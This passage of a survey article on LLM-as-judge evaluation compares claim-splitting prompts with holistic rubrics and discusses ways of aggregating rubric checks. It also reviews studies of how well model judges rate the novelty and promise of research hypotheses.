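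### Splitting the answer or the reference

The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang wrote four prompts, each for a single call:

- The first told the judge to list the claims in the candidate and check each one against the reference.
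- The second told it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered each one.
- The third asked for both lists.
- The fourth, a holistic rubric, told the judge to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, to ignore style, and not to list claims.

Each of three datasets supplied 400 candidates, two for each of 200 questions. One candidate in each pair was an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other was a false answer. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. In both datasets, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers. The table gives the percentage of candidates each judge labelled correctly.

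| Dataset and judge | Split candidate | Holistic rubric | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 (2025) | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
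| TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate scored 7 to 16 points below the holistic rubric, and splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21 points above it. The question of when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started shows why. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, and the candidate gives only the first date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate, it checked one claim, found that the reference supported it, and labelled the candidate supported. When it split the reference, it looked for two claims in the candidate, found one, and labelled the candidate partially supported.

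Checking the claims in an answer, however carefully, won't reveal what the answer leaves out. In the warfarin answer, checking each sentence could expose the false statement about paracetamol but not the missing warning about bleeding into the joint.

On ASQA, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the half answers as incomplete when they split the candidate into parts, compared with 87% and 74.5% when the reference was split instead. When they split the candidate, their overall accuracy was little better than the 50% a judge would get by calling every candidate supported.

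Reminding the judge to check for completeness doesn't seem to be enough. Zhang added such a reminder to the candidate-splitting prompt and tested it on 50 ASQA candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, while three versions of the holistic rubric scored between 88% and 94%. The judge apparently needs a list of what the answer should contain, or at least a prompt that lets it assess the answer as a whole.

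On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate did slightly better than the holistic rubric, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges Zhang tested this way. In one example, the candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, and the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the claim partially supported under the holistic rubric, perhaps because the claim is true in many places. It gave the correct label, unsupported, when either the candidate or the reference was split.

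On ASQA, asking for both lists scored 7.5 to 13 points below splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens. A long list of supported claims may have led the judge to penalize the missing ones less, though the study doesn't test this.

### How much the labels decided the result

The ASQA labels suit the reference-splitting prompt almost perfectly, because half answers were labelled incomplete for leaving out half of the reference, and the judge is instructed to look for missing parts of the reference. The result is good evidence that judges can find omissions this way, but not that experts would care about them.

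Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them ASQA half answers. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The candidate gave the right date but omitted the date Congress passed the amendment, and Zhang considered the candidate fully supported. The prompts rank in opposite orders under the two sets of labels. The table shows how many of the 60 each judge labelled correctly.

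| Judge and labels | Split candidate | Holistic rubric | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, by hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, by hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, by hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The reversal rests on nine candidates and one person's opinion, and Zhang may have known which labels the judges had given. It is also nearly inevitable, since the prompt that finds the most omissions must lose the most when omissions no longer count. But the looser labels seem right for this question, because someone who asks when the states ratified an amendment doesn't need to know when Congress voted.

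The problem is more obvious with free-form answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang counted all 100 answers as complete without checking them. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the answers. Perhaps most of them did omit something, or perhaps the references contain a lot that a good answer can leave out. A physician would know which omissions matter, but a plain reference answer, unlike DeCE's, doesn't show this.

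### Five checks and one dangerous dose

Whichever text the judge splits, its separate findings have to be combined into a verdict. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a small child's fever, and a rubric has five equally weighted checks: the answer names a suitable medicine, gives only safe doses, mentions fluids, explains how to take a temperature, and is easy to follow. The first answer does everything well except that its dose is several times too high, so it passes four checks and scores 80%. The second names the medicine, tells the parent to follow the packet's dose for the child's weight, and says nothing else. It passes three checks and scores 60%, but a paediatrician would prefer it to the first.

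Giving the dose check more weight can fix the ranking of this pair. If it counts three times as much as each other check, the dangerous answer scores 4/7 (57%) and the safe one 5/7 (71%). But a very thin answer that passes only the dose check would score 3/7 (43%) and still lose to the dangerous one. To ensure that an unsafe answer never beats a safe one, the dose check must count for more than all the other checks combined.

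Long rubrics seldom allow that. *PRBench*, by Akyürek and colleagues, deducts at most 10 points for a fault, so two criteria worth 6 points each can outweigh even the most serious one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, with weights based on finance experts' decisions. The accuracy of the final calculation has the largest weight, 10.36%, so a spreadsheet with the wrong result could in principle score almost 90%, though whatever caused the wrong result would probably lose points elsewhere too. A pass mark doesn't solve the problem either. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) passes work if its weighted sum reaches a set threshold. Under such a rule, with equal weights and a threshold of 70%, the dangerous answer would pass and the safe one would fail.

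Criteria with equal weights may still affect the total unequally. Some systems add up the judge's scores for each criterion instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between judges' scores for good and bad answers is wider on some criteria than on others. If a judge gives 0.95 or 0.05 for spelling but only 0.6 or 0.4 for safety, spelling moves the total four and a half times as much. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this, but they discard the judge's uncertainty. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that an uncertain verdict about tone then counts as much as a near-certain one about length.

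A veto fails any answer that fails a critical check, whatever its other merits. This gives the right result in the fever example, and it is how the Polish committee treated rulings with fundamental legal errors. But a single mistake by the judge can then fail a good answer. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly triggers each one 5% of the time, independently, it will fail 23% of answers that have no critical fault. The actual error rate can be much higher, as the many false alarms in *CounselBench* showed. Vetoes are therefore safest on checks that the judge rarely gets wrong, or when they send the answer to a person instead of failing it.

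The third option is to let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The judge can then treat the dangerous dose as decisive without needing a rule for it. But the evaluator no longer knows the weights, which differ between judges.

### Tests of aggregation rules

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward, a weighted sum and an overall score. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini (2024) as the judge. Other models had written a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. In one version, the judge checked each item separately and a formula added up the results, weighting essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoidance of pitfalls at 0.9. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single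 score from 1 to 10.

The overall score produced the better model, and Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums may be "brittle". Their weights have the same fault as the fever example, since an answer that falls into a pitfall loses slightly less than one that omits an essential point. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the medical results, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. The experiment also doesn't show which rule agrees better with experts on a given answer.

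*From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of combining a judge's verdicts on separate criteria, keeping the criteria and verdicts the same. It compared sums weighted by importance with a second weighting scheme, and flat lists with hierarchies that combine related criteria first. No method was consistently more accurate. The second weighting scheme gained 0.27 percentage points with one judge, and the original flat list did best with the other.

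Evaluators still have reason to consider the fever problem, because all of these rules were sums, and none let a single fault veto an answer. Sums also tend to agree on ordinary answers, because a better answer usually passes more checks of every kind. The choice of rule matters most when an otherwise excellent answer has one terrible fault, so a benchmark with few such answers will show little average difference between rules. A useful test would pair thorough but dangerous answers with thin but safe ones and see which rules rank them as the experts do.

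Adding up separate checks helps when no single fault is decisive, because mistakes on different checks partly cancel out. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a language model could replace one human rater without lowering agreement on 91 of 103 criteria for marking student responses. Adding up the criteria evened out the differences in performance on the other 12. This helps the total mark, but a student who receives comments on each criterion would still see the mistakes.

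### Scoring drilling reports

In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested three scoring protocols in oil and gas drilling, where small numerical errors matter. A system used sensor data to write sentences for drilling crews' daily reports, and judges scored how well each sentence matched one written by a human expert. The first protocol asked for a single score with minimal instructions. The second gave the judge eight weighted criteria and left it to combine them. In the third, which the team recommends, a separate program combined them.

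In one example, the expert wrote that the crew ran a 12¼-inch assembly into the hole from 6,213 to 6,401 feet. The system wrote 12½ inches, and 6,250 to 6,350 feet. The main operation matches, and that criterion carries half of the total weight, so the system's sentence could earn half marks even though the diameter and both depths are wrong.

Detailed instructions based on expert annotators' knowledge helped larger judges much more than smaller ones. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters kept track of the technical constraints well. Smaller ones misapplied the criterion weights, and Benzine and colleagues think that the structure then made their judgements worse by locking in mistakes on individual criteria. Using a program to add up the results can prevent arithmetic errors, but it can't correct wrong verdicts on individual criteria.

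Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They had judges of different sizes score about 3,000 pairs of medical answers, each pairing an answer that practitioners had approved with one that the team had altered to make it worse. Seeing a rubric helped every judge, and the smallest judges gained most. Models had written these rubrics from reference answers, which judges without a rubric never saw. Rubrics written without reference answers also helped, but by less. The two studies' results are compatible if the medical rubrics supplied knowledge. In the drilling study, the judge already had the expert's sentence for comparison, so the criteria mostly added work.

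### Controlled tests of checklists

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested checklists on eight judges, all from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods, and the checklists varied in length and in how specific their items were. The judge answered each item with yes, no or not applicable, then gave an overall verdict. Without a checklist, it explained its reasons before giving a verdict.

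When comparing two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When they scored single answers from 1 to 5, the benefits of checklists were inconsistent, and half the judges did worst with the basic checklist. No method of writing checklists was best throughout. But the scoring test probably couldn't have detected a modest benefit, because it had 250 answers and the experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

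Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with the human scores. In checklists that had lowered agreement as a whole, about 40% of the items were harmful by this measure, though usually only slightly. Most of these items looked reasonable to people who read them. A sound criterion can still lower agreement if the judge gives it more weight than the experts do.

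Checklists have a much clearer effect on whether judges agree with one another. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each reply one overall score, some pairs of judges put only 7 of the 16 chatbots in the same place. When they used a checklist of yes-or-no items, every pair agreed on at least 14. After the team removed about a third of the items, all three judges produced the same ranking.

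The last step is weak evidence, because the team chose which items to remove by looking at the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots. The rise from 7 to 14 did not depend on that selection. But judges can agree because they follow the same flawed checklist. GPT-5.2 wrote the items after seeing answers from three models, two of which, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 3 Pro, were also being ranked. If the items favoured answers like theirs, all three judges would have favoured those answers too.

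*Prosa* had no expert verdicts that could settle this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) did compare judges with people. A model split rubrics into smaller criteria and reworded the parts on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans. Clearer wording can lead judges to interpret a criterion the same way without leading them to interpret it as people intended.

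Separate verdicts also don't always need separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the same judges on the same texts, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in one call that returned a verdict on each criterion. Their main conclusions held either way, and the second method cut calls from 5,003 to 1,021. But with that method, one strong impression may influence every verdict, as happened in the essay scoring described earlier.

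### Marking by criteria and marking as a whole

Teachers have long faced the same choice between analytic marking, which scores each criterion separately, and holistic marking, which gives one overall score. Analytic marking shows students where they lost marks. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for structured judging by language models, because a single score gives no reasons and doesn't show what went wrong.

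*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues that a fixed list of criteria can't fully capture what makes work good. Examiners sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it does only fairly well on each criterion, or dull even though it does well on all of them. Work may have a strength or a flaw that no criterion covers. Criteria also overlap, so one strength can earn marks twice, and a different but equally sensible list could produce a different grade. Sadler recommends that examiners judge the work as a whole and then explain the judgement by the criteria that mattered in that case.

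Psychologists have good evidence that splitting a judgement into parts can help. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would break parole. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them, and a 2000 review of 136 studies found the same general pattern. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that counted every factor equally usually beat the experts, largely because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

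This evidence supports fixed rules less strongly for grading than for prediction. In Meehl's studies, each prediction could be checked against what later happened, but a grade can often be checked only against expert opinion. If experts think an essay is better than its criteria suggest, there may be no outcome to prove them wrong. Human inconsistency also explains much of the formulas' advantage, and a language model may be more consistent than a tired examiner, so it may gain less from a formula. Meehl also accepted that you should sometimes ignore a formula, for example when it predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight but you know that they have just broken a leg. A dangerous dose in an otherwise excellent answer is a similar exception, and a veto allows for it in advance.

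Daniel Kahneman's work in the Israeli army in the 1950s suggests a compromise in which judges score the parts separately before they judge the whole. Kahneman had interviewers ask factual questions and score recruits on six traits, one at a time, before forming an overall opinion. The sum of the six scores predicted the recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had. The interviewers' overall impression at the end did about as well as the sum, so intuition was useful once they had collected the facts separately. Furuhashi and colleagues' judges followed the same order, with the items first and a free verdict last, and this helped most of them when they compared two answers.

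### Conditions for splitting

Splitting a judgement into parts can help only if the judge makes errors that the extra steps could fix. On QAMPARI, the holistic rubric was already right more than 99% of the time, and splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens for almost no gain. A judge's inconsistency can show where splitting is worthwhile. Furuhashi and colleagues ran each judge ten times without a checklist and added a checklist only where the verdicts conflicted. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared two answers, but no significant difference when they scored single answers.

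The judge also needs a list that covers the kind of fault it is looking for. To find omissions, it needs a list of what a good answer includes, such as the reference claims in ASQA. A list of the answer's own claims can be enough to find false statements, as on TruthfulQA. The items must also fit the task, and *DEER*'s detailed rubric did so only with added guidance for each task.

Splitting a judgement into parts can't make up for missing material. When Zhang removed the reference answers from a sample of TruthfulQA items, accuracy fell from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%, whether or not the judge split the answer into claims. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three judges on seven benchmarks and found that the material a judge was given mattered more than the choice of judge. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge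 that hadn't been given the material the answers had to follow, the answers got worse on question answering and instruction following.

The judge has to be able to carry out each check reliably, which the small models in the drilling study couldn't do. Verdicts on minor criteria are especially suspect. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked research reports against 931 criteria, and their kappa was 0.48 on the "nice-to-have" ones, against 0.57 and 0.53 on the two more important levels. If a rubric adds many such items and weights them all equally, its least reliable verdicts have the most influence.

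Finally, how a judge combines its checks should depend on how people will use the result. In the DeCE study, the better method depended on how the experts had graded. A lawyer who wants to know what an answer left out needs the separate checks. A developer who wants to predict whether a lawyer would accept the answer may do better with an overall verdict, either alone or after the separate checks.

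## Judging the novelty and promise of research ideas

Combining checks assumes that someone can say what to check, which is unusually hard for research ideas. An idea's novelty depends on what everyone else in the field has already tried, which no rubric can list. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, note that experts can often tell when two ideas are similar but struggle to explain what makes an idea novel. A combination of two known methods may count as novel or routine, depending on whether a specialist would have found it obvious. Promise is even harder to judge because it depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the idea is true.

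The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts on research ideas about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but models that reviewed papers rarely criticised them for lacking novelty.

### Scientists rate hypotheses based on their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran a much larger test. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted from each preprint the puzzle it addresses, some background and its hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. The researchers sent five of these to an author of the preprint, who rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue it. After a comprehension test and checks for careless answers, the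 team had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Three judges from 2025 rated the hypotheses with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. Deep Research came closest, so searching the web may have helped a little. The researchers also tried personas, in which the judge saw the scientist's own hypotheses and rated from that scientist's perspective. This helped in most settings, but it didn't significantly help Deep Research and made novelty ratings less accurate.

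A correlation of 0.35 is low, but we don't know how high it could be, because only one scientist rated each hypothesis. If a scientist's ratings were as reliable as the psychiatrists' ratings on their best criterion (0.30), even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only √0.30, or about 0.55. Some scientists are also harsher than others, which lowers a correlation calculated across all of them.

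The judges rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ones very low ratings. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. A narrow range doesn't by itself lower a correlation, but a judge that uses only a few whole numbers can't separate ideas of different quality.

Bao and colleagues also used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated both members of a pair, so differences in how harshly scientists rate didn't matter. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the same hypothesis as the scientist, first when it scored the two separately and then when it compared them directly.

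| Judge | Novelty, separate | Novelty, direct | Feasibility, separate | Feasibility, direct | Probability, separate | Probability, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 | 61 | 41 | 59 | 55 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 55 | 40 | 56 | 48 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 53 | 36 | 58 | 43 | 60 |

The judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a miss, so figures below 50% don't mean that the judges tended to prefer the worse hypothesis. Direct comparison didn't allow ties, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. But its verdicts changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses, or asked whether B was worse than A instead of whether A was better than B.

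In another test, on 5,000 of the puzzles, two of the judges rated both the models' hypotheses and the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20. The corresponding averages from Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6.67 and 4.36. Ratings for feasibility and probability barely differed. The scientists in the survey didn't rate their own hypotheses, so these data can't show that the judges' preference is wrong.

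### Whether experts share the preference for model-written ideas

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) did compare the two kinds of work with experts' help. They studied research questions, which are easier to judge than full ideas because they don't commit to a method. They reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers and had models propose five questions from the same background literature. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro (both 2026) scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work.

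When the judges scored each question alone, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions together, that share rose to 49%, and the share of ties fell by about as much. Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing where the questions came from. The table shows which question each rater considered less obvious.

| Rater | GPT-5.5's question | The paper's question | Tie |
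|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The design exaggerates the judges' preference because GPT-5.5's entry was the best of its five questions. A judge with no real preference would still tend to score the best of five above a single question. But this doesn't explain why both experts preferred the paper's question.

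The experts said that many of the model's questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. The judges could detect this when asked how closely each question was tied to its sources. They found the paper's question broader in 82% and 90% of the pairs.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that these narrowness verdicts align strongly with the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness, because the judges' choices matched the first expert's in 72% and 76% of pairs. But given how often each rater made each choice, chance alone would produce about 66% and 71%. The judges matched the second expert in 46% and 50% of pairs, slightly below chance. Looking for narrowness therefore led the judges to the experts' overall preference but did little to help them identify the exceptions. The experts themselves agreed on only 60% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.2, so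 there was little agreement on individual pairs for a judge to match.

The judges may even have given narrow questions higher scores. When the researchers changed the instructions so that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, the average originality score it gave its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90. Narrow questions usually name a specific dataset or method, and judges in other fields have also favoured specific detail.

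### How the prompt changes the verdict

A judge's opinion of an idea's novelty can depend heavily on how the judge is asked. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on submissions to ICLR 2026. The novel ideas came from accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their research area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers with the opposite profile.

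In a second set, the researchers replaced the rejected papers with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they assumed were less novel than the top papers. A computer science professor who didn't know the sources agreed in all 30 pairs that the team checked, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong.

Two of the prompts differed mainly in whether they included a sentence telling the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. The prompt without it simply asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a model-written idea, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) was 52.6 percentage points less accurate without the sentence, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of pairs. Ties counted as errors, so some of these changes may be from a clear choice to a tie. On pairs of human-written papers, the same edit changed accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by 21 for Claude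 Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A developer who tested the prompts only on human-written papers would therefore have concluded that GPT-5.4 was the less sensitive of the two to this change in wording.

The format of the idea matters less, though not for every judge. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote each abstract as a short plan stating a purpose and a mechanism. When judges labelled single ideas as novel or not, this change of format lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 8 points on the set with model-written ideas but barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's.

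Some judges did well in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on human-written ideas and 0.89 on the set with model-written ones. But the ideas came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings, and most decisions about novelty are closer. The instability is also a problem for claims about systems that generate ideas. When the researchers compared a stronger and a weaker system, changing the prompt alone altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger system's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

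### Following a reviewer's steps

One possible remedy is to have the judge work as a reviewer does, by identifying what the idea contributes, finding the most similar earlier work, and comparing them. Schopf and Färber's benchmark, RINoBench, tests the first and third steps. It has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, with scores from 1 to 5 based on reviewers' novelty ratings. The judge gets about 25 related papers per idea in its prompt, so it doesn't have to search. It must identify the idea's main contributions, compare them with the related papers, and then give a score and a reason.

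GPT-5 (August 2025) had the highest macro-F1 of seven models, at only 0.17. Its scores were off by 0.93 points on average, which Schopf and Färber consider a relatively small error. But a judge that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86, with a lower macro-F1 of 0.10. None of the models gave the lowest score to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it.

The written reasons were much better. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and it made up almost nothing. Schopf and Färber mention that Afzal and colleagues also found close agreement between models' and reviewers' reasoning about novelty.

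The coverage figures are somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 added about as many points of its own as the reviewers had made, and a longer list is likely to cover more. Schopf and Färber also removed ideas if the reviewers' arguments relied on earlier work missing from the supplied papers, and those are the cases where a reviewer's own knowledge of the field matters most.

The models identified many of the same similarities and differences as the reviewers but gave different scores, apparently because they could not judge how much each difference mattered. A reviewer and a model may both write that an idea combines two known methods, but the reviewer also knows whether the combination is surprising or one that any specialist would have tried.

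Adding a search for earlier work hasn't solved this problem. Sternlicht and colleagues tested two systems built for the purpose, running each with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4. Idea Novelty Checker retrieves papers, filters and ranks them, and compares the idea with the best matches. AI-Scientist searches a database of papers repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. In each case, the same model scored 8 to 29 macro-F1 points higher with their cheapest plain prompt, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost.

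A weak search engine doesn't seem to be the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts. Retrieved papers can also mislead a judge. In one case, reviewers had praised an idea that combined two concepts. The judge praised it too, but after it was given a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

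This comparison doesn't rule out that reviewer-like steps could help. The two systems used their own prompts, and small changes in wording can have large effects, so the prompts may explain part of the difference. A fairer test would give each system and the plain prompt the same definition of novelty and threshold. It should also check whether the search found the papers an expert would cite, to separate failures of search from failures of comparison.

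### Learning from scientists' ratings

The other remedy doesn't require anyone to describe how experts decide. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score for novelty, feasibility and probability. For each of these, training reduces the following quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

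A is the hypothesis the scientist rated higher, B is the other hypothesis, r is the model's score, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Suppose the gap is 3 and λ is 1. The loss is about 3.05 if the model scores A and B equally, but only 0.69 if it scores A three points higher. Over many pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of hypotheses scientists prefer.

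Bao and colleagues tested a version of their model trained only on biology, using pairs of hypotheses rated by scientists whose ratings weren't in its training data. It chose the scientist's preferred hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. A social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%. They report that their models beat the strongest alternatives by up to 27%.

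That figure appears to refer to judges and other models that score each hypothesis separately. Deep Research reached 59–61% when it compared the hypotheses directly. Across the four fields, a single model trained on all of them scored 62–63% on novelty, 57–66% on feasibility and 64–68% on probability. Its lead over direct comparison is therefore small on novelty and may not exist on feasibility. But it has the advantage that the order of the hypotheses can't affect its choice, because it scores them separately.

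Bao and colleagues also say that their models agree with scientists more often than human reviewers agree with each other, which they put at 61% of the time. They calculated that figure from reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, by checking whether the second reviewers of two papers favoured the same paper as the first reviewers. But different people usually reviewed the two papers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse the order. The trained model had an easier task, because a single scientist had rated both hypotheses. A second scientist would have to rate the same hypotheses to show whether the model predicts a scientist's preferences better than a colleague could.

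The results suggest that a model can learn a criterion that nobody has fully stated. The rubric defined novelty only as how much an idea adds new elements to the puzzle and background. The prompted judges had this definition, but the trained model also had thousands of examples of how scientists applied it. It seems to have learned more than a general sense of quality, since versions trained only on novelty scored 41–49% on feasibility, slightly worse than guessing. The biology version beat the general one on biology by about 3 to 6 points, which suggests that biologists' standards differ somewhat from those of other scientists.

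A developer can't read a learned criterion the way they would read a rubric. The model may have learned what scientists look for, or only something that tends to accompany it, as detail often accompanies accuracy. The criterion may also go out of date, because what counts as novel changes as a field advances. Bao and colleagues expect models like theirs to need recalibration.

### Whether the scientists' ratings are worth copying

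Matching experts' ratings is a poor goal if those ratings are biased. Scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. They also rated these hypotheses as more feasible and probable, but less novel.

The trained model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, so it could have learned to rate anything similar to them as probable and anything different as novel, without knowing much about the field. This shortcut probably explains only part of its success. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, went with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower and a probability rating about 0.3 points higher, on a nine-point scale. One could test the shortcut by ranking each pair only by similarity to the scientist's hypothesis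 and counting how often the ranking matches the scientist's choice. Bao and colleagues tested a different measure, distance from the puzzle and background, which did little better than chance on novelty.

A preference for familiar ideas can reflect knowledge as well as bias. An idea close to a scientist's own work is less new to that scientist, who may also know from experience that the experiment is feasible. The ratings alone can't separate such knowledge from a fondness for one's own ideas. Ratings from scientists in the same field who have no hypothesis of their own on the puzzle could help separate the two, especially if these scientists didn't know which ideas came from a model. Everyone in the survey knew that the hypotheses were AI-generated.

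Some biases are easier to avoid, by choosing which ratings to train a judge on. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, but they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. This judge was trained on those three ratings, so it shouldn't learn the senior scientists' reluctance. A judge trained on willingness to pursue could learn it. It would also favour safe ideas, because a one-point increase in the probability rating raised willingness by 0.31 points, while a one-point increase in the novelty rating raised it by only 0.12.

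### Checking experts and judges against later outcomes

Unlike an essay grade, a rating of a hypothesis can sometimes be proved wrong. Hypotheses that scientists rate as probable should turn out to be true more often than those they rate as improbable. But expert ratings don't always predict outcomes. The pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's disease, for example, didn't correlate with survival. Bao and colleagues recommend judging AI's effect on discovery by later adoption, experimental results and long-term influence as well as by expert opinion.

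Scientists decide which ideas to adopt and which papers to cite, so adoption and citations can reflect their preference for familiar work. Experimental results depend less on expert opinion and are a better test of whether a hypothesis is true, but they exist only for ideas that someone chose to pursue, and researchers often don't publish failures. Bao and colleagues found no statement of a null result or expectation in about three quarters of abstracts in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. A judge tested only against published results could therefore look good just by approving nearly every idea.

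A better test would record scientists' and judges' ratings first, then test every hypothesis in a random sample of those on which they disagree. If the hypotheses that only the judges rated probable held up as often as those that only the scientists did, there would be little reason to train judges to copy scientists' ratings of probability. Limiting the test to hypotheses that researchers can check with existing data would keep the cost down. The judges' training data would have to end before the results appeared, because otherwise the judges could reproduce results from that data.
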